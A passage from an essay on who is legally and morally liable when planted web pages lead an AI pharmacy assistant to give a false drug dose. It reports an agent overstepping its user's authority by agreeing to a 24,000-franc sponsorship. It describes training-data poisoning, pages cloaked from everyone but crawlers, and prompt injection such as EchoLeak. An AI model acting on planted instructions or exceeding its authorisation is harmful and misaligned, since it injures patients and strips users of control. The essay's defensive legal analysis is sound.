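An American court might dismiss the claim under Section 230 before considering these issues. Common Crawl writes none of the text in its archive, so it has a stronger case for immunity than the developer. In *Parker v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Pennsylvania used Section 230 to reject a defamation claim over Google's archive of posts from Usenet, an early discussion system. The EU's exemptions for caching and hosting fit less well, because Common Crawl chooses what to copy and keeps the copies permanently.

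In a product liability claim, the customer would treat the archive as a raw material. Under the American Law Institute's third restatement on product liability, a supplier is liable if its material was contaminated, but not if the material was sound and the manufacturer used it badly. The customer would argue that the planted pages were contamination, and Common Crawl would answer that an archive should contain accurate copies of pages, even false ones. Common Crawl has the better argument, and American courts are reluctant to treat information as a product anyway. The EU directive excludes the content of digital files, so Common Crawl wouldn't need the exemption for open-source software.

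A misrepresentation claim requires a false statement, and Common Crawl doesn't say that the pages are true. Its quality labels carry slightly more risk. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which hadn't made or sold the shoes but had given them its seal of approval. A label that rates a page's writing implies much less about safety than that seal did, but a label such as "reliable medical information" would be more like the seal.

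The customer has no contract with Common Crawl, so can't sue it for breach of contract. If the customer won against Common Crawl on other grounds, Common Crawl might use the indemnity in its terms of use to recover the 200,000 from the developer.

### A seller that promises clean data

A company that sells data with a guarantee is in a much weaker position. If the seller guarantees that the data contains no planted pages, the developer can sue for breach of contract without proving that the seller was careless. A promise to screen for known attacks is narrower, and the seller keeps it by doing the screening properly, even if some planted pages get through. The word "clean" by itself is risky for the buyer, because in the data trade it may only mean that someone has removed duplicates and broken text.

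The contract may also limit what the developer can recover. Suppose the developer pays 500,000 for the data and the contract caps the seller's liability at that amount. If retraining the model costs 4 million, the developer bears the other 3.5 million.

The injured customer is not a party to this contract but can sometimes rely on the seller's promise indirectly. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school officials allegedly wrote glowing references for a man while hiding complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old pupil said he molested her. California's Supreme Court let her sue the officials even though she had never seen the references. Likewise, a seller that falsely tells a developer that its medical data has passed expert review endangers patients who will never see that claim.

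English courts can reach a similar result. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger who was hurt when it crashed. A seller that certifies data for medical use is in much the same position.

Both cases give little support to a claim against a free archive that makes no such promise. In *Randi W.*, the court relied on what the officials had written and did not impose a general duty to disclose what they knew.

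### A provider that ignores a warning

Common Crawl's position gets worse if a researcher reports the 300 addresses and it does nothing. It would then know of a specific danger, and an employee might be able to post a public notice in an hour. In England, Common Crawl could argue that it only failed to prevent someone else's wrong, but it would still be distributing the pages. In the US, Section 230 would probably still protect it.

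That protection may not cover a broken promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman said Yahoo had promised to remove fake profiles posted by her former boyfriend but left them up. The Ninth Circuit rejected her negligence claim but allowed one based on the promise. The customer in the dosage case would struggle to bring such a claim, because Common Crawl would have made any promise to the researcher. A developer that relied on the promise and trained on the pages would have a better claim.

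A copyright dispute over removal has already begun. In June 2026, the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a legal letter on behalf of US publishers. Tobitt reports that the trade body accuses Common Crawl of confirming that it was following publishers' instructions and then saying, after long delays, that technical costs had prevented it from doing so. The publishers' lawyers are considering whether such statements were "fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations". Common Crawl denies misleading publishers and says it can't edit published files without breaking their integrity. It would be safer for Common Crawl to tell people exactly what "removal" means before they rely on it.

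Suppose the developer downloads the archive in December, the researcher reports the pages in January and training starts in March. Deleting the pages from the archive in January would not remove them from the developer's copy. A public notice could still prevent the injury, but only if the developer checks such notices before training.

### Whether archives should be liable

The strongest argument against liability is that it could close public archives. If one attack injured 100 people like the customer, their losses would total 20 million. Common Crawl gives its data away, so it can't raise prices to cover that risk. The largest developers would keep using their own crawlers, but researchers would lose a collection that more than 12,000 papers have cited.

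Archives are already losing material for other reasons. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (Bode, 2026) describes publishers' fear that AI companies will take training data from the Internet Archive. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites research showing that owners are more likely to hold back valuable content. Losing honest pages could make planted ones more dangerous. If 250 of an archive's 10,000 pages about a drug are planted and half the honest pages disappear, the planted share rises from 2.5 to 4.9 per cent. However, these publishers are worried about copying, so their decisions don't show how an archive would respond to lawsuits over injuries.

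Supporters of liability can reply that nobody but the crawler's operator sees the page when it is captured. If the attacker's server shows the false dose only to crawlers, a developer that opens the page months later may find nothing wrong. Only the operator can fetch the page again immediately, from an ordinary browser and a different network address, and compare the two versions.

Common Crawl could do this for one page in a thousand, or 2.2 million pages a month. Many would differ for innocent reasons, such as changing advertisements, and an attacker could still target only OpenAI's crawler. The argument therefore supports a modest duty to keep good records, run affordable spot checks and pass on warnings, but not a duty to know the right dose of every drug. Courts can reasonably expect more from a seller that charges for checked medical data.

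### The archive as a witness

An archive such as Common Crawl may be more useful to the customer as a source of evidence than as a defendant. The attacker wants to hide the planted pages, and the developer may not want to reveal what it trained on. Common Crawl has no similar reason to withhold evidence, but if the customer can sue it too, it has a reason to keep less data.

Its captures can also narrow down when someone changed a page. If the October copy gives the correct dose and the November copy gives the false one, the change happened between the two visits. Because many training sets come from Common Crawl, its copy may be the text the developer used.

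A hash makes it easier to prove that a copy is genuine. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify a digital copy by its hash, often without testifying at trial. Common Crawl's hashes use SHA-1, an older method. Researchers showed in 2017 that someone can build two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a newer method would be safer.

The archive can't prove that a page never existed, because the crawler misses most of the web. A capture also shows only what the server sent to Common Crawl, which may differ from what it sent to the developer.

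Applying the publishers' demand for full deletion to planted pages would be a mistake, because it could destroy the customer's best evidence. A provider could instead block new downloads of the page and keep a sealed copy, with its date and hash, for a court to inspect.

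## The deployer, and how the loss is divided

The customer in the dosage case has probably never heard of the archive or the company that trained the model. They know the pharmacy because its name was on the assistant, and they can usually sue it in a local court. The pharmacy may also hold the only record of the conversation. The customer's lawyer will therefore write to the pharmacy first, and the pharmacy, as the deployer, will try to pass some of the loss to the developer and the attacker.

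### A company and its own chatbot

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. That was wrong, and the same answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt flew, then applied for the discount, and Air Canada refused.

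Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

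A pharmacy could distinguish the case by showing that it had tested carefully and was deliberately attacked. It would then have a stronger argument that it took reasonable care than Air Canada, which didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The decision also doesn't bind other courts. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* comments that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court.

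Still, Moffatt had lost only money, so the ruling could help someone whose bank's own chatbot gives them a scammer's telephone number. It would help the victim in the payment variant less, because that victim didn't rely on a false statement.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, went further in May 2026. A beauty clinic's chatbot had told a user that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they weren't. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic and won, and has published the judgment. The clinic argued that another company had built the chatbot, that the chatbot had drawn only on accurate text from the clinic's website, and that nobody could tell why it had gone wrong. The court rejected these defences. It held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot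 and could control how it communicated.

The court added that the clinic would have lost even under the more lenient rules for wrongs committed by third parties. Patients were bound to ask about the directors' qualifications, and after the complaint the clinic had easily fixed the fault with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which it could have added before launch. The court also rejected the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. It said that many people trust a machine more than a human, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

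Questions about doses are just as predictable at a pharmacy. But the court only ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 for a warning letter. The case involved no injury to compensate and no attacker. The ruling wasn't final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

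DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds no similar US decision, but suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots say. Strict liability fits the German order better than it fits *Moffatt*, where the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

### What the deployer chooses

The customer's case against the pharmacy depends a good deal on how the pharmacy set up the assistant. In version B, an assistant that read only a licensed drug database would never have seen the attacker's pages. A pharmacy that lets its assistant read the open web has accepted a risk it could have avoided, and has to explain what other precautions it took.

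The pharmacy also decides what the assistant may do without approval. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, by Bush and Gray, describes a "lethal trifecta": an agent that has access to sensitive data, reads content that strangers can control, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the worst leaks, even if the model still obeys hidden commands. The book's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract company files by sending a single email, without the user doing anything. This advice is less useful against a false dose, which does its damage through an ordinary answer and needs no sensitive data.

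Finally, the pharmacy decides what to log. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to divide liability mainly by using the log to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. He had authorised it to contact people but not to spend that money.

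In the payment variant, a good log might record that the customer approved a payment to a known supplier, the assistant opened a planted page, and the account number then changed. That would be evidence against the attacker and whoever let the assistant act on a stranger's instructions. In version A, the log contains only a question and a wrong answer, which doesn't help a court choose between the developer and the pharmacy.

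### When the deployer counts as the manufacturer

A pharmacy that puts its own name on the assistant is a manufacturer under the EU's new product liability directive. The definition DataGuidance quotes also covers a company that develops a product for its own use, so a pharmacy that builds an assistant in-house is a manufacturer even if it never sells it.

In the *Ford Italia* case of December 2024, about a faulty airbag, the EU's Court of Justice held that a supplier can count as the producer if its name matches the manufacturer's trade mark, even if the supplier didn't put the name on the car. According to the court's announcement, reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the supplier and the actual producer may each be liable for the whole loss. The case was about the old directive, but if courts apply the same reasoning to the new one, a pharmacy group's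 national subsidiary could be liable for an assistant that another company in the group built under their shared brand.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product. Under the preamble published by the Council of the European Union (2024), substantial modifications include changes to the product's original intended functions, so turning a general writing assistant into a dosage adviser could qualify.

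A company that is liable only because it modified the product has a defence if it can prove that the harm came from a part it didn't change. This defence would fit version A well if the pharmacy adapted the model to its own catalogue and the false dose was already in the model it received. But it doesn't help a pharmacy that also put its name on the assistant.

### When the assistant leaks personal data

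If a hidden command makes the assistant send out customers' records, the company has duties that it wouldn't have if the assistant gave a false dose. Bush and Gray say that a leak of electronic health information through prompt injection is a breach under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that the company has to notify people. It generally has 60 days after discovering the breach to tell patients. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so they need a claim under state law.

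The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter on timing and more generous to victims. A company normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, and may owe them compensation. In a 2023 case about hackers who attacked Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can be compensated for the fear that their data will be misused. It also held that an organisation is not excused just because criminals caused the breach. To avoid liability, the organisation must prove that it was in no way responsible, which would be hard for a pharmacy whose AI assistant followed instructions on a stranger's web page.

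### Dividing 200,000 when nobody finds the attacker

Suppose a jury in the dosage case assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the attacker, 25 per cent to the developer and 15 per cent to the pharmacy. Their shares of the 200,000 are 120,000, 50,000 and 30,000. If nobody finds the attacker, someone else has to bear the 120,000.

Under **joint and several liability**, the customer can collect the full 200,000 from either company. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable when two or more defendants* gives the usual justification, that it is worse to leave an innocent person uncompensated than to overcharge a defendant who was only slightly at fault. A company that has paid more than its share can then claim **contribution** from the others. With the attacker missing, the companies would split the loss 25 to 15, so the developer would bear 125,000 and the pharmacy 75,000. The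 pharmacy can claim contribution from the developer only if the developer is also liable. If the developer took reasonable care or has immunity, the pharmacy may have to bear the full 200,000.

Under **several-only liability**, each defendant pays only its own percentage, and the customer bears whatever can't be collected. Arkansas applies this rule to personal injury, according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020). The American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026) lists Alabama as keeping full joint and several liability. Most states use something in between. In Texas, for example, a defendant pays only its own percentage unless it bears most of the responsibility. It can also ask the jury to assign a share to someone who isn't in court, and Texas has a procedure for doing this with an unknown criminal.

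#### Comparing carelessness with a deliberate wrong

Under a several-only rule, the result depends on whether the jury may assign a share of fault to the attacker. The Indiana Supreme Court allowed this in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013), a case against a motel owner who had allegedly failed to protect a guest from a killer. The guest's estate argued that a careless business shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by blaming the crime it had a duty to prevent. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have accepted that argument. The Indiana court rejected it because the state's statute defines fault to include intentional acts and requires juries to consider the fault of people who aren't parties to the case.

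In the Utah Supreme Court's *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), a care company faced a claim that it had carelessly hired and supervised a worker who sexually assaulted a child. The court likewise let the company have the worker's share of the fault counted.

The American Law Institute proposes a compromise in section 14 of its restatement on apportionment. Under it, a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong pays its own share plus the wrongdoer's. The pharmacy could therefore owe its own 30,000 plus the wrongdoer's 120,000, but not the developer's 50,000.

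In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own percentage of the fault for pain and suffering. The table assumes that 50,000 of the customer's loss is pain and suffering, that both companies were negligent, and that any contribution between them follows their percentages.

| Rule | Developer bears | Pharmacy bears | Customer bears | Pharmacy pays if the developer can't pay |
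|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 125,000 | 75,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Several only, attacker counted | 50,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Several only, attacker not counted | 125,000 | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| Restatement section 14 | 125,000 | 75,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| California | 106,250 | 63,750 | 30,000 | 157,500 |

Three of the rules give different results only when one of the two companies can't pay. The difference matters if the developer is small or based abroad.

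The percentages are also open to argument. The Indiana court noted that a jury may assign more responsibility to a careless landowner than to the criminal, for example because the crime couldn't have happened without the landowner's mistake. A jury could assign the pharmacy more than 15 per cent if the pharmacy had ignored a warning about the planted pages. If a jury assigned 90 per cent to the attacker in a several-only state, the customer would recover only 20,000.

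English courts keep joint and several liability and divide the loss between defendants as they find just and equitable. They can order one defendant to reimburse another in full. Liability under the EU directive is also joint and several, whatever part the attacker played.

### How contracts move the loss

These rules decide what the companies owe the customer. A contract between the companies can then change who finally pays.

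In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud generally capped liability at the fees the customer had paid over 12 months. Each company promised to defend its business customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as claims that the model's training had infringed copyright. These promises didn't cover a patient's injury. OpenAI's terms required business customers to indemnify it against third-party claims over applications the customers had built. Developers revise such terms often, and large customers can negotiate different ones.

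Suppose the pharmacy pays the developer 40,000 a year. It compensates the customer in full, then claims the developer's 125,000 contribution. If the cap applies to that claim, the pharmacy recovers 40,000 and bears 160,000. If the customer sues the developer instead, the cap doesn't protect the developer, because the customer never agreed to it. But the developer could use the indemnity to demand its money back from the pharmacy. The pharmacy could dispute that demand, because American courts often require clear wording before they let a company use an indemnity to recover the cost of its own negligence.

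A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms. Penningtons Manches Cooper recommend warranties about the integrity of the data, rights to audit the supplier or see its documents, deadlines for reporting incidents, and an explicit division of liability. A data warranty would be valuable in version A, where only the developer can inspect the training data, but of little use in version B if the pharmacy chose the websites itself.

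Terms for individual users are stricter still. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms disclaimed responsibility for output from third-party services, including through its browsing feature, and capped liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. The law can limit such clauses. In England, for instance, a business can't exclude liability for injuring someone through negligence.

Lost money gets less protection, which matters for agents that make payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. US payment rules give the bank some support, because a transfer by someone to whom the customer gave access generally doesn't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop it. It is unclear whether software counts as such a person, or whether an agent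 acting on an attacker's hidden command is still using the access its owner gave it. A victim who can't recover from the bank would have to turn to the company that supplied the agent, whose terms may cap the claim.

### What insurers will cover

One planted page can cause losses that fall under several kinds of insurance. The customer's overdose would normally fall under the pharmacy's general or professional liability policy. Leaked records belong under cyber insurance, and a payment to a criminal under crime insurance, if the policy covers payments that someone tricked software into making.

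Insurers have started to limit this cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest exclusion could refuse to pay for the overdose. Bush and Gray report that cyber insurers have begun asking about AI governance at renewal, and may exclude AI incidents if the company has no documented risk assessment.

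Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy could suit an assistant whose accuracy falls after an update. It fits version A less clearly if the false dose was already in the model when the insurer assessed it, because the model's performance wouldn't have fallen since.

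Losses from planted content are also hard to insure because one attack on a popular model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. An insurer can't spread that risk by covering many businesses if they all use the same model.

### Putting the loss on the cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If no precaution is worth its cost, the party pays for the occasional accident and includes the expense in its prices.

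| Party | Version A: training | Version B: retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Can avoid the harm for nothing, but liability has little effect on someone nobody can find | The same |
| Crawl provider | Can date pages and pass on warnings, but can't cheaply judge doses | Often not involved |
| Developer | Cheapest at screening the training data, because one screening protects every deployer | Cheapest if it runs the search tool and chooses its sources |
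| Deployer | Can't see the training data, but can check each answer against a drug reference | Cheapest if it chooses the sources, and can also check each answer |

In version B, the argument usually leads to whoever chose the sources. The Hamm court's reasoning supports the same conclusion, because it relied partly on how easily the clinic had fixed its chatbot. A pharmacy can foresee that customers will ask about doses, even if it can't foresee every false statement on the web.

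The main objection, as Version A shows, is that more than one party may have to act to avoid the harm efficiently. The earlier example of a developer that supplies 100 pharmacy chains illustrates the problem.

If the pharmacies bear every loss, they will check their answers against a drug reference, but the developer has no legal reason to spend 60,000 a year on screening that would prevent another 1 million of expected harm. If the developer bears every loss, it will screen the data, but the pharmacies have no legal reason to spend a total of 3 million a year on checks that would prevent another 9 million.

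Supporters of Calabresi's approach can reply that the companies could fix this by contract. A developer that bore the whole loss could require every pharmacy to check doses, and pharmacies that bore it could pay the developer to screen its data. That works if the companies can bargain and each can verify what the other has done. A pharmacy that must accept standard terms, with no right to inspect the training data, can do neither. A negligence rule that applies to both companies avoids some of this difficulty, because each can be liable for failing to take its own worthwhile precautions. But the court then has to estimate what each precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

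## Moral responsibility

Under strict liability, a pharmacy that took every sensible precaution can still owe 200,000 to the customer in the dosage case, while a penniless attacker who is plainly to blame pays nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that looking only at who has to pay leaves out a good deal, such as who owes the victim an explanation.

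### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that people can be blamed for an action only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) specifies that they must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely between alternatives. But ignorance isn't always an excuse. For example, a pharmacist who never opens safety notices can't defend themselves by saying they hadn't heard about a recall.

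The attacker easily meets both conditions. They wrote the pages, knew the dose was false and wanted models to repeat it. Not knowing who would be hurt doesn't excuse them, just as it wouldn't excuse someone who left poisoned sweets in a park.

The crawl provider controls what its crawler copies, but it cannot realistically know that 300 pages out of two billion state a false dose. It deserves little or no blame unless someone reported the pages and it failed to pass on the warning.

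Nobody at the developer knew about the pages either, but the developer knew that the web contains mistaken and hostile pages. It chose the filters, and it could have tested the finished model with questions about common drugs before releasing it. How much blame it deserves depends on how much filtering and testing it did and whether it offered the model for medical use.

The pharmacy knew customers would ask about doses and act on the answers, and it could have checked each answer against a drug reference at little cost. If it didn't, its failure is easier to identify than the developer's and equally serious in versions A and B.

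### Many hands

"The developer" of an AI model may be thousands of people. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the same difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted willingly, taking into account the excuses that apply to each test.

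Suppose an engineer at the developer chose weak filters, a manager refused to pay for better ones, and a director cancelled tests of the model's medical answers so that it could be released a month earlier. The engineer might say that the manager left them no choice, and the manager might say that enough planted pages would have passed the better filters anyway. The director has no obvious excuse. An investigator can check both excuses against emails and test results.

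This approach works less well when each decision was reasonable on its own but the decisions together allowed the harm. The developer may have assumed that any pharmacy would check doses, while the pharmacy assumed that the developer had tested the model on them. Even then, someone was probably responsible for asking whether these assumptions were correct.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing: the problem of many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. She and her colleagues later revisited all four for machine learning (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022). The last three have counterparts in disputes over AI models. Developers point out, correctly, that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its own chatbot. Developers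 also write contracts that cap their liability at a year's fees.

An attacker gives the companies one more excuse, because they can blame a person who is guilty. Blaming that person is more persuasive than blaming a computer, and it can distract people from asking what the companies did.

### Whether planted content opens a responsibility gap

Matthias argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Traditionally, a manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, which lets the operator predict and control it. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible, and otherwise the operator is. Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its maker can only test it with examples. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve. The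 programmer loses control in stages, and some of that control passes to the environment in which the machine learns.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

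Version A fits part of this argument, because the developer can't inspect the model to see which doses it has learned. But the lift learned from people's ordinary use of it, whereas the model learned from content that an attacker had planted. The attacker therefore gained some of the control that the developer lost, and is responsible for the harm even if hard to identify, so there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. His argument fits better if the model gives the wrong dose because it confused two drugs with similar names.

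If the attacker stays hidden, the customer has nobody to confront, but this is a problem of evidence that an investigator can solve by finding the attacker. The companies can't use Matthias's argument to excuse themselves entirely, because he accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift that keeps learning in use without properly advertising its dangers. A developer that finishes training before release can also test what the model has learned, an opportunity the maker of such a lift doesn't have.

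Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides replies to this argument into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that find it worrying. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that it exists. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt such systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new technology. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of terrible choices. That hardly applies to the dosage case, since nobody faced a terrible choice about giving the right dose.

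In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Answering can mean explaining what happened, giving reassurance or apologising. The developer and the pharmacy would both have to answer to the customer, however careful they had been. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using AI has a general duty to guard against its usual risks. That duty might extend to Common Crawl, which seems too much to ask of an archive that only copies pages.

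Kiener sees a dilemma here, because it is impractical to question everyone and unfair to question only a few. The dilemma is less troubling in the dosage case, where the customer can start with the pharmacy and the pharmacy can question the developer. Critics could also object that people who ask who is responsible often want somebody to blame, and that an explanation from a blameless company won't satisfy them. Kiener replies that blame may still follow if the answers reveal a fault.

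### Whether the attacker's guilt lessens everyone else's

In a 1985 passage that Kiener quotes, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", meaning that one person's guilt doesn't leave less blame for others. If two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible. By this reasoning, the attacker's guilt doesn't reduce any blame the companies deserve.

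The dosage case is more complicated because the injury depended on both the planted pages and the missing check. Kiener accepts that a person's degree of responsibility may depend on how much they contributed, but notes that philosophers measure contributions differently. On one view, a cause is something without which the harm wouldn't have happened, so the attacker and the pharmacy each contributed fully. On another, a cause is more like a push, so each supplied only part of the force.

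One way to test the companies' argument without settling that dispute is to replace the attacker with an honest blogger who mistyped the dose. The pharmacy would still have skipped the same check and known just as much about the risk, so it would deserve as much blame.

The pharmacy would have an excuse if the attacker disguised the page so well that even a careful company would have believed it. Because that excuse depends on how convincing the page was, an equally convincing page that contained an honest mistake would excuse the pharmacy just as well.

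Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided, because the customer lost 200,000 and no more. A pharmacy that pays 15 per cent of the compensation shouldn't conclude that it bears only 15 per cent of the blame.

### Why a deliberate act seems to explain everything

Many people would still say that the attacker was the real cause of the injury. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain such judgments in *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) reports that they thought people pick out as "the cause" either something abnormal or a free and deliberate human act. After a fire, people blame the dropped cigarette, not the oxygen. In another of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them. The second person's act displaces the first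 as the cause of the fire, though a light breeze that revived the flames would not.

Critics complained that Hart and Honoré had relied on their own sense of how people use words. Summers reports that psychologists have since tested the idea. In an experiment based on the bracken fire, participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to the wind. This helps explain why the companies would want to talk about the attacker.

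Other experiments are less helpful to the companies. In one, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants are allowed to. Later the receptionist needs to take an important message but has no pens left. Participants rated whether each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The professor averaged 2.2 and the assistant −1.2, even though both usually took pens. People also tend to see a failure to act as a cause when somebody was supposed to act. Pharmacists are supposed to check doses, so people may well see the missing check as a cause too, even when there was also a deliberate crime.

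Summers treats Hart and Honoré's theory as an account of how judges reason, and leaves open whether they should reason that way. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, argues that a free act by one person doesn't end another person's moral responsibility. In his main example, a man who wants an enemy dead truthfully tells a known gunman that the enemy murdered the gunman's beloved. The gunman freely decides to take revenge, as the man had hoped. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold the informer liable, but thinks the informer is as much to blame for the killing as if he had fired the gun himself.

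The developer and the pharmacy didn't want anyone to plant pages, so they are much less guilty than the informer. But Blomberg also finds it plausible that someone who carelessly causes another person's wrongdoing deserves some of the blame for it. A similar judgment seems fair for a company that skipped an obvious precaution against attackers.

### Profit, luck and motive

A developer that copied web pages without permission may have wronged the sites' owners, but the customer isn't one of them. Permission wouldn't have made the model's dose correct either, and an attacker trying to reach the model would gladly have given it. If the developer made a fortune from the model, that matters more, because a company that makes money by exposing other people to a risk can fairly be expected to spend some of it on reducing that risk. If the developer ignored requests to stay away, it should also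 have expected some owners to retaliate and has less excuse for being unprepared, though neither its profit nor its conduct excuses the attacker.

Luck also complicates blame. Two developers may use the same filters and tests, yet an attacker's planted pages reach only one of their models, and someone ends up in hospital as a result. If people deserve blame only for what they can control, the two developers deserve the same amount, which is none if both were careful. Most people would still feel differently about the developer whose model caused the harm.

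The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and called it bad luck. According to Kiener, this is because the driver owes the child's family an answer, even though he isn't to blame. In the same way, the attacked developer owes the customer an explanation that the lucky developer doesn't owe anyone. The attacked developer would do a further wrong if it said only that it was the victim of a crime.

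Two developers who were equally careless behaved equally badly, even if by luck only one of them caused an injury. A court would treat them very differently, because the developer who caused no injury has no victim who could sue.

The attacker's motive can also affect how much blame they deserve. Some site owners plant false content to protect their work, as described earlier. If one of them posts a false drug dose to spoil a model that copies the site, and a stranger ends up in hospital, the owner is less to blame than someone who wanted to hurt patients. How much less depends on what the owner knew. An owner who realised that people ask chatbots about medicines knowingly risked strangers' health, even if their complaint against the developer was just.

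The companies would also find it harder to present this owner's act as the whole explanation for the injury. Hart and Honoré gave special weight to acts "intended to bring about what in fact happens", and the owner didn't intend the injury.

### Where moral and legal answers part

Strict liability can make a blameless company pay compensation. Supporters can say that such an order isn't an accusation, and that the pharmacy, which profits from the assistant, should bear the loss before the customer does. The cheapest-avoider argument discussed earlier may also support them. Opponents can reply that the public will take a judgment against the pharmacy as proof that it behaved badly, and that the rule treats careful and careless companies alike.

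The law can also spare a company that is to blame. A court may decide that the attacker's crime relieves the company of liability, Section 230 may protect an archive that ignored a warning, and the victim in the payment variant may recover nothing because they lost only money. Defenders of these limits can argue that companies need to know in advance what they may have to pay for, and that unlimited claims could force useful services to close. Critics can argue that a company is still at fault when its carelessness loses someone's savings, and that it has less reason to improve if it knows nobody can sue it.

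These limits need a stronger justification than strict liability does. A blameless company that has to pay damages can often insure against the cost or include it in its prices. When a blameworthy company avoids liability, the loss stays with a victim who could have done little to prevent it.

Courts are also better at awarding money than at getting explanations. Companies often settle without admitting fault, so the customer might receive the full 200,000 and never learn why the assistant gave the wrong dose. Fear of liability can also discourage a company from apologising. Under a 2006 statute in England, an apology does not by itself count as an admission of negligence, so the pharmacy could apologise and still dispute the claim.
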